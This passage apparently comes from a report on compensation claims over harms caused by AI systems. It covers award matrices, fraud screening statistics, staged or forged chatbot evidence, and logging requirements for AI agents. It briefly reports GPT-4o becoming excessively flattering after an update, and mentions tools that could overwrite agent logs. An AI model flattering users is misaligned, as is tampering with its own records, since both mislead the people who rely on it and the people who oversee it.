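| Approvals by version A | 1–2 months without benefit | 3–5 months | 6 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | €1,500 | €4,000 | €9,000 |
| 20 to 79, if paid in full | €1,500 | €4,000 | €9,000 |
| 20 to 79, if paid in proportion | €675 | €1,800 | €4,050 |
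| Fewer than 20 | Individual review only | Individual review only | Individual review only |

The proportional awards are 45% of the full ones. If long and short gaps are equally common in all three groups, the change caused losses of €27 million in total. The adjudicator's choice for the middle group then has these effects, leaving aside any awards after individual review:

| Award to the middle group | Total paid | Paid to people the change did not harm | Harmed people's losses left unpaid |
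|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €21.0 million | €1.05 million | €7.05 million |
| 45% | €26.4 million | €4.02 million | €4.62 million |
| In full | €33.0 million | €7.65 million | €1.65 million |

Proportional awards bring the agency's total payout closest to the harm it caused, but they don't minimise the money that goes to people the change did not harm or fails to reach people it did. Paying the middle group nothing does the least damage if leaving a euro of real loss unpaid is less than 1.22 times as bad as paying a euro to someone unharmed. Above that ratio, paying the group in full does the least damage. The better reason for proportional awards is that losing €3,000 is usually more than twice as hard on a household as losing €1,500.

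The case of the woman who lost her flat shows that the middle cell is also too wide. Version A approved her in 70 runs out of 100, so she falls in the middle cell, and a proportional award for her two months would be €675. If an adjudicator had heard her case on its own, she would have proved causation on the balance of probabilities and could have recovered the full €2,000 in missed payments and argued separately about the flat.

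Suppose the middle group consists of 1,500 people with an average approval rate of 65%, all at 50% or above, and 2,500 people with an average of 33%, all below 50%. Paying the 1,500 in full and the 2,500 nothing would be consistent with the balance of probabilities. Across all 24,000 claims, 875 people whom the change had not harmed would then be paid, and 1,375 harmed people would get nothing. That is 2,250 mistakes, compared with 2,700 from paying only the top group.

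However, the new boundary at 50% requires a more accurate estimate from the re-runs. If version A would approve a claimant 55% of the time in the long run, she has about a one-in-seven chance of getting fewer than 50 approvals in 100 runs and losing. With 1,000 runs, the chance falls below one in 1,000. Engineers could save money by doing the extra runs only for people who get between 40 and 60 approvals in the first 100.

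If the parties can agree on proportional payment, a sliding scale like the NFL's would suit the middle group better than a single percentage. The woman would receive 70% of her actual €2,000, or €1,400. A sampling error of five percentage points would then change her award by €100 instead of deciding whether she got anything.

Individual review would help people whose losses do not fit the columns, such as the woman with her flat, and people whose files contain mistakes. It would do little for someone with a correct file and an approval rate of 45%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the software's randomness. No document can show how a run that never took place would have ended.

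### What these figures assume

The matrix treats version A's approval rate as the probability of causation. As in the woman's case, this is only an approximation unless version B refuses the claimant every time. If version B refuses her in 60 of 100 runs and version A approves her in 45 of 100, the probability could be anywhere from 8% to 75%, too wide a range to place her in a cell with confidence. Engineers should therefore re-run every file under version B as well.

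To re-run her case, the engineers need the original file, instructions, cut-off score and data sources. If a data supplier has since corrected the claimant's income, version A may approve her because of the correction, and the matrix will wrongly show the change of version as the cause instead of the error in the data. Even with the original records, the re-runs test only the software. If caseworkers often overrode version A's recommendations, an approval in a re-run does not mean that she would have kept her benefit.

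The total provides a check on the re-runs. If the re-runs indicated that the change caused many more than 9,000 refusals, either they were faulty or version B had also approved people whom version A would have refused. Re-running a random sample of the 126,000 approved files through version A would help show which.

Claimants with missing files need their own cell, because putting them in the bottom group would reward the agency for losing records. If the files went missing by chance, these claimants have the same average probability of causation as all 24,000, 37.5%, and a proportional award could use that figure. The figure would be too low if the agency had been more likely to delete files after a successful appeal, because the missing files would then probably include a larger share of people whom version A would have approved.

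## Detecting false claims without rejecting true ones

A claims matrix that sets fixed payments based on a few documents is quick to use, but it also makes false claims easy to file. Mass-claims bodies therefore need ways to detect fraud, and any method that detects much of it will also flag some honest claimants.

A claim can fail even when the claimant is honest. In the invented benefits case, version A would also have refused about 15,000 of the 24,000 claimants. Those people have genuine refusal letters and cannot know what version A would have done, so they have not lied. Fraud controls should look for people who misstate facts they know, such as who they are, whether they used the system or what they lost.

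| False claim | Main controls | Honest claimant they may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Identity check | Someone who has changed her name or has no passport |
| Same claim filed twice | Comparison of names and other identifying details | Relatives with similar names |
| Real person who was never exposed | Matching against exposure records | Someone who used another person's account |
| Exaggerated or invented injury | Second reading of the medical evidence, random audit | Someone whose diagnosis doctors disagree about |
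| Claim manufactured by a recruiter or lawyer | Sworn statement, comparison of claims from one source, recovery of payments | Honest client of a dishonest firm |

Duplicates are the easiest false claims to find, but apparent matches still need checking. For its category A claims, the UN Compensation Commission used software that compared names, passport numbers, nationalities and years of birth. The software labelled each match a "possible duplicate" and held it back until staff had analysed it. Any claim that proved to be separate went back into the queue. Much of the duplication was innocent, because several governments had sent the same claims more than once and the commission had loaded some claims into its computers twice. The panel expected to miss duplicates where the forms lacked details, so it asked governments to keep accurate records of whom they paid.

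### Fraud that one file cannot reveal

Professionals who manufacture claims usually get the paperwork right, so the evidence against them tends to be in patterns across many files. In 2005 Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. Twelve doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 of the claimants. Thousands of the same people had earlier claimed for asbestosis, although few people have both diseases. Jack described the diagnoses as "manufactured for money". A claims officer who read one file would have seen only an X-ray report with a doctor's signature. Lawyers exposed the problem by counting the claims per doctor and comparing the names with an asbestos fund's records.

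The settlement over the diet drugs known as fen-phen paid people whose heart scans showed leaking valves. In November 2002 Judge Harvey Bartle ordered the settlement trust to audit every claim for the larger awards, after evidence that some doctors had approved claims without a sound medical basis. An independent cardiologist then reviewed each claimant's scan. A claim passed if the first doctor's finding had a reasonable medical basis, even if the second doctor would have graded the leak slightly lower. This is a good rule for any injury that experts grade by eye. But auditing every claim is slow, and honest claimants had to wait with everyone else.

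After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a Texas lawyer filed claims for more than 40,000 people who had supposedly worked on fishing boats. Many had never agreed to be clients. Contacting a few hundred of the supposed clients directly would have revealed this early and cheaply. Prosecutors charged the lawyer and several people who had helped gather the names, and in 2016 jurors acquitted the lawyer and convicted others. The court had meanwhile appointed Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to investigate fraud in the settlement programme and recover money the programme should not have paid.

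Nobody knows how common such claims are overall. Inside Class Actions, a blog by lawyers who defend companies, cites a 2018 estimate by a federal civil rules subcommittee that up to 40% or 50% of claims in large American injury litigations turn out to be unsupportable. Some of those claimants had never used the product, and others did not have the injury. But the estimate did not come from an audit, and a person can make an unsupportable claim honestly, for instance by misremembering which brand she bought.

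### Claims that software files in bulk

Class-action settlements that pay small sums to anyone who fills in a form attract a different kind of fraud. Foley & Lardner's *A Trap for the Unwary* cites a 2017 court filing about a settlement in which nearly 5,500 claims came from one internet address and almost 1,000 listed the same single-family home as their address. The law firm presents this as evidence that people are using AI to file claims, but the case is too old to involve today's chatbots, and simple scripts could have filed the claims.

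A $30 million settlement over children's privacy on YouTube shows how much false claims could reduce payments to valid claimants. By mid-December 2025 the administrator had received more than 4 million claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gets Final Nod to End YouTube Young Viewer Privacy Suit* (2026). Attorneys expected about 1 million to be valid, according to Stoll Berne's *Judge Approves $30M Settlement with Google Over Children's YouTube Data Collection*. After $9 million in legal fees, a million claimants would get about $21 each, and four million would get about $5. The judge asked whether final approval should wait for the audit of claims, Courthouse News reports, but granted it the same day. In another YouTube settlement, covering about 21,000 users, a judge promised to refer the organisations behind an "outrageous" flood of fake claims to federal prosecutors, according to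 Law360's *Marschke v. YouTube, LLC et al*.

None of these figures separates claims that AI wrote from claims that people or simpler programs filed. Software can also file a true claim. In a settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul, ClaimClam used AI to find settlements its customers might qualify for and tried to submit tens of thousands of claims and opt-outs at once. Inside Class Actions reports that the administrator rejected them, partly because ClaimClam had given people incorrect or misleading information. Judge William Orrick upheld the rejection in 2023, reasoning that bulk filing makes it harder for an administrator to contact claimants directly and weed out fraud. But he let ClaimClam's customers file again individually, which sensibly blocked the method without punishing the people who had used it.

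An adjudicator should treat AI-written statements similarly. If 500 people in the benefits case describe their evictions in nearly identical paragraphs, a recruiter may have invented the stories, or they may all have asked the same chatbot for help because they find official forms difficult. The dates, landlords' names and rent arrears in the statements are better evidence than the wording.

### How many flagged claims are genuine

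Suppose a claims body receives 100,000 claims, of which 5% are false. Its screening software flags 90% of the false claims, or 4,500, and misses the other 500. It also flags 1,900 genuine claims, so about 30% of the 6,400 flagged claimants are honest, even though the software wrongly flags only 2% of genuine claims.

The share of honest people among those flagged depends heavily on how much fraud there was to begin with:

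| False claims among the 100,000 | Claims flagged | Genuine claims among those flagged | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,440 | 1,990 | 82% |
| 5% | 6,400 | 1,900 | 30% |
| 40% | 37,200 | 1,200 | 3% |

A claims body that borrows screening software from a fraud-ridden programme may therefore find that most of the people it flags are honest.

A flag should lead to a review, not a refusal. If reviewers recognise 95% of the false claims among the 6,400 flagged and wrongly reject 5% of the genuine ones, they refuse 4,275 false claims and 95 genuine ones. Compared with automatic refusal, review prevents 1,805 wrongful refusals but lets through 225 more false claims. At two hours a file, reviewing the flagged claims would take about eight officers a year, against about 125 to review all 100,000 claims.

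Reviewers need evidence that the software did not have. If the software flagged a woman because her name was missing from a list, a reviewer who consults the same list will repeat the mistake. Reviewers should tell her what raised the doubt, because she may be able to settle it with a single document.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher one for a particular group. Suppose 5,000 of the 95,000 genuine claimants live in hostels or shared housing, and the software flags 20% of them because so many claims come from the same addresses. They account for 1,000 of the 1,900 wrongful flags, while the rate for the other genuine claimants is 1%.

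### Los Angeles County and the 81% estimate

A dispute in Los Angeles shows how hard it is to estimate fraud when records are poor. In April 2025 the county agreed to pay $4 billion to people who said they had been sexually abused as children in its juvenile halls, foster homes and shelters. Sharman's *L.A. County Begins Making Nearly $5 Billion in Payouts to Survivors* reports that the number of claimants grew from about 6,800 to 11,000. *In the biggest sex abuse settlement in U.S. history* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reported that some of them said they had received cash to sue. *LA County DA calls for delay in sex abuse settlement payments* (ABC7, 2026) reported that seven people said recruiters had paid them, in at least two cases for made-up claims. Their law firm, which represented nearly a quarter of the claimants, denied paying anyone to sue. A claim can still be true even if a recruiter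 improperly paid the person who made it.

In response, LA County (2025) required every claimant to give a detailed written account under penalty of perjury. Retired judges would assess the claims and could demand more proof from anyone they suspected. The law firm's clients faced an extra review, possibly with interviews. The county acknowledged that missing records had limited its own checks of claims dating back as far as 1959. Sworn statements are useful for later prosecutions, but they provide little protection against false claims when nobody can check them.

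In June 2026 Los Angeles County District Attorney Nathan Hochman asked a court to halt all settlement payments until the end of the year. His office's *Ex Parte Application to Intervene and Stay Disbursement of Settlement Funds* (2026) puts the share of fraudulent claims at up to 81% but gives no breakdown of that figure. The office had collected data from several government databases, partly to check whether claimants had lived at the institutions where they said they were abused. But it had not finished analysing the data, and it lacked complete information for many claimants. Daily Journal's *Judge gives Hochman more time to support fraud claims* (2026) describes the allegation more cautiously, as thousands of claims that "may contain indicators of fraud".

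An indicator of fraud may be only a missing record. Suppose, as an illustration, that 81% of 10,000 claimants had no matching housing record, that no false claimant had one, and that the records of 60% of the genuine claimants had been lost. Then 5,250 claims would be false, or about 53% of the total, and the other 2,850 people without a record would be telling the truth. To estimate fraud from a count of missing records, investigators need to know how often the records of genuine residents survive. They could find out by searching for the records of people whose stays other documents already prove.

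Hochman argued that money would be harder to trace and recover once it was paid, and that every false award left less for real victims. Lawyers for claimants replied that many of their clients were gravely ill or had taken out high-interest loans while they waited. Nine of the claimants' law firms told Hochman that they opposed the application, and about as many supported it. MyNewsLA's *Judge Denies DA Hochman's Request to Stay Abuse Payouts* (2026) reports that on 25 June Judge Lawrence Riff refused to stop the payments.

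Hochman's argument about recovering money is a good reason for holding back doubtful claims, but not for freezing every claim. In the example of 100,000 claims, a freeze would delay 95,000 honest people, while holding only the flagged claims would delay 1,900 of them. Hochman was open to clearing verified hardship cases first. The office also offered some leniency to people who admitted false claims and identified their recruiters, which may be the best way to reach the organisers.

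### What a clean audit proves

Auditors often check a random sample to estimate how much fraud remains. If they find no false claims in a sample of 300, the rate among all claims could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 1,000 false claims in 100,000. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. If they find three false claims in the 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

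The 1% limit holds only if the auditors recognise every false claim they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 2%. Auditors who only compare files with the claimants' own documents may recognise hardly any, because forged documents usually support the claim.

A random sample is also a poor way to find one small group of fraudsters. If a recruiter has planted 200 false claims among the 100,000, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of missing all of them. Auditors should therefore add targeted checks, such as counting claims per lawyer, doctor, bank account and internet address. They need to report those results separately, because they can't estimate the overall rate of false claims from claims they chose for looking suspicious.

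Screening software also needs a random audit of the claims it doesn't flag. Without one, a claims body learns how many flagged claims were false but not how many false claims the software missed. With the figures used earlier, about one unflagged claim in 190 is false, and auditors who checked 300 of them would find no false claims about a fifth of the time. They would need to check several thousand to estimate reliably how many the software misses.

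### Fabricated and staged AI evidence

A person who says a chatbot harmed her will often have a screenshot. On its own, a screenshot is weak evidence, because anyone can edit a web page before capturing it or ask another chatbot to write a convincing conversation.

Courts have faced a similar problem in lawsuits by passengers who say that Uber drivers sexually assaulted or harassed them. MyJoyOnline reported that in July 2025 Uber told the court that 21 claimants had submitted suspect receipts and 90 had supplied neither a receipt nor an adequate explanation. There were more than 2,450 lawsuits at the time. Uber said that some receipts had arithmetic errors, wrong formatting or times earlier than the ride, and that some seemed to come from websites that generate fake receipts. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* of April 2026 sent the judge in charge of the lawsuits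 a dispute over Uber's subpoena to the operators of such websites, citing the court's "efforts to curb the submission of fraudulent ride receipts".

Mistakes in a fake chat expose only careless forgers. The chat might name a model that the provider had not yet released on the chat's claimed date, but a more careful forger would check the release date. Genuine chats can also have unusual formatting, since providers often redesign their products and users change their settings.

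Replaying a conversation is of limited help in checking a claimant's transcript. A chatbot's outputs are partly random, so its failure to repeat the alleged words does not prove that the claimant invented them. If the provider kept the model, an expert can calculate how likely it was to produce each word in the transcript, and a long passage of very unlikely words would be suspicious. But the expert needs the full context, including any hidden instructions and stored memories. A forger could also pass this test by having the same model write the fake.

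Some claimants may submit a real conversation that they staged. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. A screenshot of that answer doesn't show the other attempts, so the adjudicator needs the whole conversation and the account's other conversations from around the same time. Repeated attempts don't prove fraud, because a person in crisis may also keep rephrasing a question until the chatbot answers. A better sign of staging is the lack of any later medical visit, purchase or message to a friend that fits the claimed injury. A staged answer can still help other claimants, because it shows what the system can produce.

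Shared accounts cause the opposite problem, since a genuine user, such as a teenager on a parent's subscription, may not appear in the records. The claimants' lawyers in the Uber litigation made the same point about passengers whose friends had ordered the ride. An adjudicator can ask the account holder for a sworn statement and check whether the device, the time of day and the content of the messages fit the claimant. Duplicate checks need an exception for these accounts, because two people in one household may each have a valid claim.

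### Comparing the claimant's copy with the provider's record

The provider can also cheat by altering its logs or handing over only those that help its case. An adjudicator can check both sides' evidence by comparing the claimant's copy of a conversation with the provider's.

| Result | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The copies agree | The conversation is genuine, though the user may have staged it | Other conversations in the account |
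| The claimant's copy has extra text | The claimant added it, or the provider deleted or never stored it | Phone backups, message counts, usage bills |
| The provider's record has extra text | The claimant left it out, or the provider added it | Original file on the claimant's device |
| The provider has no such conversation | The claimant invented it, used someone else's account, or claimed after the log had expired | Household accounts, the provider's deletion dates |

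The Uber court's procedure requires both sides to look for evidence of the ride. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 5* requires each claimant to produce a genuine receipt or disclose details of the ride. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed Amended] Pretrial Order No. 10* (2025), Uber must search its own records for the trip even if those details are incomplete, and discuss the matter with the claimant's lawyer. If Uber still cannot find the trip, it may omit the trip information. A claimant who later supplies better details gets a new answer within 90 days. Claims bodies could use the same procedure for chatbot conversations, with claimants supplying the account name, approximate date and a remembered phrase instead of ride details.

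The same court has inquired into the preservation of S-RAD, software that Uber uses to assess the safety risk of pairing a driver with a passenger (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stipulation re Extension of Time to File Response re S-RAD Preservation*, 2026). A receipt can confirm that a ride took place, but a claimant would need S-RAD records to show what the software had predicted about it.

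Tamper-evident logging can make later changes to a record visible, but it cannot reveal a conversation that the provider never logged. Copies saved by many claimants can help expose missing conversations. Suppose a provider has removed 5% of the damaging conversations from its records, and 60 claimants each happened to save a copy of a damaging conversation. If the removals were unrelated to who had kept a copy, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 conversations will be missing from the provider's records. A single claimant with a missing conversation might look like a forger, but several with matching phone backups would cast doubt on the provider's records for everyone. Claimants should give their copies to the adjudicator before the provider hands over its logs, so that neither side can adjust its version to fit the other's.

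## What the AI system has to record

Investigators can replay a decision or match a claim to a log only if the system recorded the necessary facts when it acted. Providers and deployers therefore have to choose what to record before anyone makes a claim. They can base that choice on what a claimant has to prove: which version of the system was involved, what it did, what caused the harmful event and what injury followed.

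### The minimum for any claim

Any claim needs an exposure record that links the person, the time, the version of the system and its output. An organisation may hold all four facts and still be unable to link them. In the invented benefits case, the woman's file might give only the date she was refused. If an engineer's notes show that version B replaced version A at nine that morning, nobody could tell which version assessed her.

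An exposure record should identify the exact model and the developer's exact instructions to it, because either can change while the product's name stays the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an example of each. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which became excessively flattering. The following month xAI changed the system prompt, or standing instructions, of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

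The agency needs these records for the people version B approved as well as for those it refused. If it has the four facts for everyone, an adjudicator can match claims to a list, compare versions and decide simple claims such as an overcharge on a bill. Re-running a decision requires much more information.

### Twelve requirements at three levels

Mahale, whose measures of a step's effect appeared earlier, also specifies what a provider must record for those measures to be calculated. The specification has twelve requirements at three levels, and each level includes the ones below it. It starts from the documentation and logs that European law requires of providers. Mahale considers these enough to monitor a system's overall risk, but not to trace the cause of one decision.

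To let an investigator reconstruct what happened, the provider must:

- give each decision an identifier, number its steps and note which earlier step supplied each step's input
- label every step as a model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch
- keep each step's input and output, or a code calculated from them that would expose any later change, with the content itself stored elsewhere
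- produce the final decision by a fixed, recorded rule that does not itself use a model.

To let an investigator re-run the decision with one step changed, the provider must also:

- derive every random choice from a recorded key
- keep the probabilities from which the model chose each token, or a summary of them
- record the model version, the software, the type of processor and whether server load can affect the results
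- mark each tool according to what happens if someone runs it again
- save outside data as the system read it, with the time of reading.

To let the parties contest the result, the provider and its partners must:

- keep the record for as long as the technical documentation
- make one company responsible for the whole record, or use a shared identifier and state which company holds which part
- report whether each measured effect pushed towards or against the outcome, and how many cases the method could not measure.

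Requiring a fixed decision rule restricts the system's design as well as its record-keeping. A rule such as "Refuse anyone who scores below 50" would meet the requirement. If a second model read the score and decided, its randomness would affect every measurement. Some AI agents make decisions this way, although an investigator could still define the outcome as something a simple program can check, such as whether the agent closed the file.

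According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already record enough to reconstruct a decision, and the important next step is to record enough to re-run it. But nobody has tested the specification on a live system, and no provider has tried to comply with it. Mahale estimated the costs by reasoning rather than measurement.

An adjudicator often doesn't need everything on the list. In the earlier replay of the woman's case, engineers ran her file 100 times through each version. They needed the file, the data, both versions and a record of the original equipment, but no random keys or stored probabilities. The keys and probabilities become important when several companies supplied parts of the system and the adjudicator has to decide which step changed the outcome.

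Sardianos and colleagues propose that the deployer publish a signed statement, before the system starts work, of what the system will and will not record. A tribunal could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. They would also limit what investigators may conclude from each kind of record. Investigators would need replays to claim causation, and confirmation from recorders run by separate organisations to name a responsible party. The second requirement is stricter than the balance of probabilities demands. If a company's own log shows that its component failed, an adjudicator has little need for another company to confirm it.

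Official standards may eventually establish a common log format. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* sets out requirements and an information model for event logs, and a European standard on the same subject is in preparation. Neither was final in June 2026, according to Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

### Random numbers, probabilities and tools

Recording randomness takes very little effort if engineers plan for it. The random numbers that decide a model's choice of tokens often come from a running sequence, so the numbers a step receives depend on how many the earlier steps used. Suppose the original run used 300 numbers before the model began its recommendation. In the replay, a corrected income record makes an earlier step 12 tokens shorter. The recommendation now starts at number 289 instead of 301, so the replay differs from the original in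 its random numbers as well as in the income record.

Mahale's solution is to calculate each random number from the decision's identifier, the step and the run. The recommendation then gets the same numbers whatever happened before it, and the provider has to store only a short key. Nobody can add this afterwards, because if the software discarded its random numbers, a replay has to use new ones. A step that had no effect can then appear as important as the decisive one.

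A deployer may need the supplier's help to meet this requirement. Sardianos and colleagues note that recorded randomness helps only if the deployer runs the model itself or the supplier reveals the random settings. If the supplier keeps those settings secret and changes the model without notice, they advise investigators not to base any causal claim on replay. An agency that wants replayable decisions therefore needs to negotiate for them before it buys the system.

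The probabilities take up the most space in the record because there may be 100,000 of them for every token the model writes. An investigator wants more than the chosen token's probability because the replay runs the model on slightly different text, which slightly changes the probabilities. If the tokens are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, the random number is a point on that line and selects the token it lands on. When a token near the start grows a little, all the later ones shift, and the same point may land on a different token.

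Mahale measured this with artificial probabilities. When two sets of probabilities differed by 18%, the same random number chose the same token between 0.44% and 63% of the time, and the rate was lowest with 100,000 possible tokens. A method that compares the two sets directly chose the same token 82% of the time, regardless of the number of possible tokens. Real models usually concentrate most of the probability on a few tokens, so the gap between the methods may be smaller for them.

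Leaving the probabilities out of the log makes the results less precise but doesn't prevent an investigation. An engineer who still has the exact model can run the original text through it again and regenerate the probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. A provider that keeps its old models therefore has much less reason to store the probabilities.

Tools need labels because a replay could otherwise repeat the harm. Mahale sorts tools into four classes. A pure tool, such as a calculator, changes nothing. An idempotent tool, such as one that sets a file's status to "closed", has no further effect if it runs again. A reversible tool, such as one that puts a payment on hold, does something that staff can undo. An unsafe tool, such as one that sends money or a letter, does something that nobody can undo.

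During a replay, the software must block calls to unsafe tools and record each blocked call. It can return the tool's original response instead, but only if the altered run makes the same request. If the corrected income record leads the agent to request a payment that it didn't request in the original run, there is no original response to return. The investigator would then need a simulated response, with the weaknesses of simulation described earlier.

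### One refusal, field by field

A log entry for the woman's refusal might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Finding that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | File 20711 | That the system assessed this woman |
| Decision and time | Decision 5093, 12 March, 09:14 | Which steps belong to her refusal |
| Version | Version B, with the exact model and instructions | Which version assessed her |
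| Case file | The file as the software received it | Whether version A would have approved her |
| Income record | €1,500 a month, two years old, read at 09:14 | Whether out-of-date data produced the refusal |
| Model's output | Score of 41 out of 100, with written reasons | What the system put out |
| Decision rule | Refuse below 50 | Whether the agency's cut-off produced the refusal |
| Random key | Decision 5093, step 4, run 0 | Which step made the difference on this run |
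| Equipment | Software versions and processor type | Whether a changed result on replay came from the correction or the equipment |
| Caseworker | Officer 112, could overrule, had the file open for nine seconds, approved at 09:31 | Whether a human decision broke the causal chain |
| Tool call | Sent refusal letter at 09:32, unsafe to re-run | That the software carried out the refusal |
| Consequence | Payments stopped on 1 April | How long the refusal left her without money |
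| Other records | Income supplier's log, under decision 5093 | Which company was responsible for the old data |

Other evidence, such as a deployment history or the woman's bank statements, can fill some of these gaps, but the random key can only come from the log. The income record may be just as hard to recover, because a supplier that overwrites old entries can't say what its database contained in March.

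A log can easily leave out that the caseworker had the file open for only nine seconds. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from the non-profit OWASP, under which the record of an approval should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. An entry could contain all of these without showing whether the caseworker had read anything. How long a file was open is only a rough guide to whether someone read it, but nine seconds is too short to check a benefit claim.

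### When a complete log does not answer the question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can be complete and unaltered and still not settle the legal question. Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events. To answer one, a record must label the events in legally relevant terms and contain the relationship on which the answer depends.

In Janssen's main example, one AI agent is permitted to read confidential documents about a company deal, and another is permitted to send messages to a trading desk. The legal question is whether information from the documents reached the traders. Adjudicators can't answer it from a log that lists only the two actions, with their times and permissions. The log would also have to record that the documents were confidential and that the desk must not receive information from them, and trace the message's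 content back to its source.

Janssen applies the same reasoning to whether protected data left a controlled system, whether an agent's authority was valid when it acted, and whether a human could have intervened. The last question also arises in the benefits case, where "Approved, 09:31" doesn't show whether the caseworker had the power to overrule the system or enough time to do so.

The argument is close to true by definition, since adjudicators can't answer a question from a record that lacks the information they need, but it is still useful as a checklist for designers. An adjudicator with one claim can look beyond the log by questioning the caseworker or reading her job description. With 24,000 claims, nobody will question a caseworker about each one, so missing labels and links are a more serious problem.

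Janssen predicts that logging more events without labels and links will add little. A planned experiment, not yet run, would give the same cases to three panels of experts, one with a plain log, one with a log that has links, and one with a log that has both links and labels. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the one with links and labels, the theory would be wrong or trivial.

Labels also carry a risk, because the company under suspicion usually writes them. A provider could label a confidential message "routine". The record should therefore keep the original event next to the label, so that an adjudicator can check the label against it.

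Even accurate labels and links do not prove but-for causation. They might show that the woman's old income record reached the model, but not that the model would have approved her with the correct one. Proving that requires a replay or some other comparison. Janssen also leaves out statistical questions that depend on many decisions, such as whether a system discriminates.

### Scoring models and chatbots

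A scoring model without randomness needs the shortest record. If the agency keeps the inputs, the exact version, the score and the cut-off, an engineer can recalculate the result. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) adds version control that can reproduce earlier states of the system, and a history of the model and its data. The inputs should include both the original document and the value the software took from it. If version B misread weekly payslips, an engineer could find the mistake only by comparing the payslip with the income figure the model received.

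For a chatbot, the provider needs to record the full conversation and everything else the model received, including the system prompt, web pages and any memories saved from earlier conversations. The user may never have seen this other material, so her copy of the chat can't replace the provider's record. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of each part of the product, including its safety filters.

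Filter results, such as the self-harm flags in the Raine lawsuit, matter for both causation and fault. An adjudicator assessing a filter's effect would need to know what it detected, how the product responded and what appeared on the user's screen. A dangerous answer did not harm the user if a filter blocked it. The log should also include answers that the user asked the chatbot to replace, since she may have read them first.

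### AI agents

Agents need longer records because harm may result from a sequence of actions. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what to report when someone attacks an AI agent. Their list includes everything the model received, the reasoning it wrote, what it read from and wrote to memory, and where outside data came from. Much of it would also be useful in an injury claim.

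Several items on the list concern the difference between what an agent could do and what it did. A product description may list 30 tools, while the agent that caused the harm used only two. The designers may have intended a person to approve each payment, but a user may have later switched approval off. A record of the design alone would be misleading in both cases. The log should also show whether the agent was acting with the user's permissions or its own, and which person or agent gave it the task, because that person or agent may be responsible.

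Sardianos and colleagues would record an agent's activity at five points it can't avoid if it is to act: when it calls a model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds easily overlooked events, including refused requests, permission checks, newly installed skills and access to passwords. It reports that most agents keep only a simple log file, which a malicious tool could overwrite.

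A log can be too detailed or not detailed enough. If an agent operates a web browser, its log may record a click on a particular spot on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues would translate this into something an adjudicator can understand, such as "clicked the approve button". Ezell and colleagues suggest recording a tool's state before and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of an online shopping basket. Without that record, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the agent ordered the wrong item or the user had put it in the basket earlier.

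Timestamps from different computers can mislead because their clocks may disagree. If the income supplier's clock is two seconds slow, its log may show that it answered a request before the agency sent it. Mahale's numbered steps, each linked to the step that supplied its input, preserve the order without relying on clocks.

### Automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have already had to decide how much a machine should record before an accident. They distinguish the event data recorder (EDR), which stores data from around the time of a crash, from the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by the co-chair of the UN working group on both, explains that the group wanted enough data to establish the cause of a crash and the status of the automated system and the driver. An adjudicator needs the driver's status because control can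 pass between the car and the driver.

Chapter 8 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, contains the rules for the data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that car makers' representatives pointed out a lack of common rules for data availability, access and retrieval. They also noted that some countries wanted extra data, such as the vehicle's location, which the regulation does not require.

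The event data recorder leaves out even more. The UN rules published on EUR-Lex exclude the vehicle identification number, the location, the driver's details, and the date and time of the event. This protects drivers' privacy, but the recorder alone can't provide a minimum exposure record. Investigators need a police report or a similar document to connect its data to a particular crash.

Regulators and engineers have also disagreed about how many seconds to keep. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends keeping the five seconds before the event, on the ground that no evidence shows a longer recording would change any crash analysis. A draft UN regulation on fully automated driving would require images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in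 five seconds and 195 in seven.

SAE's argument is reasonable for working out speed and braking, but SAE published the recommendation before automated driving was in commercial use. If a car's software misidentified a stopped lorry ten seconds before impact, neither recording would include the original mistake. Starting a recording whenever the software reclassified a nearby object would capture more of these errors, but also many harmless ones.

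The UN's vehicle forum approved the new rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but they are not yet final. Under the procedure in a July notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

### Storage, and the case for recording less

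Most of this information is cheap to store. Suppose the benefits system makes a million decisions, each with ten steps, including five model calls that each read 8,000 tokens and write 500. Assume also that a token takes four bytes as text, each applicant sends two megabytes of scanned documents, and storage costs €20 per terabyte per month. These figures are invented but plausible.

| Record | Size per decision | Size for a million decisions | Storage cost per year |
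|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure record | 500 bytes | 0.5 gigabytes | Under €1 |
| Random keys | 320 bytes | 0.3 gigabytes | Under €1 |
| Text and labels for every step | 200 kilobytes | 200 gigabytes | €48 |
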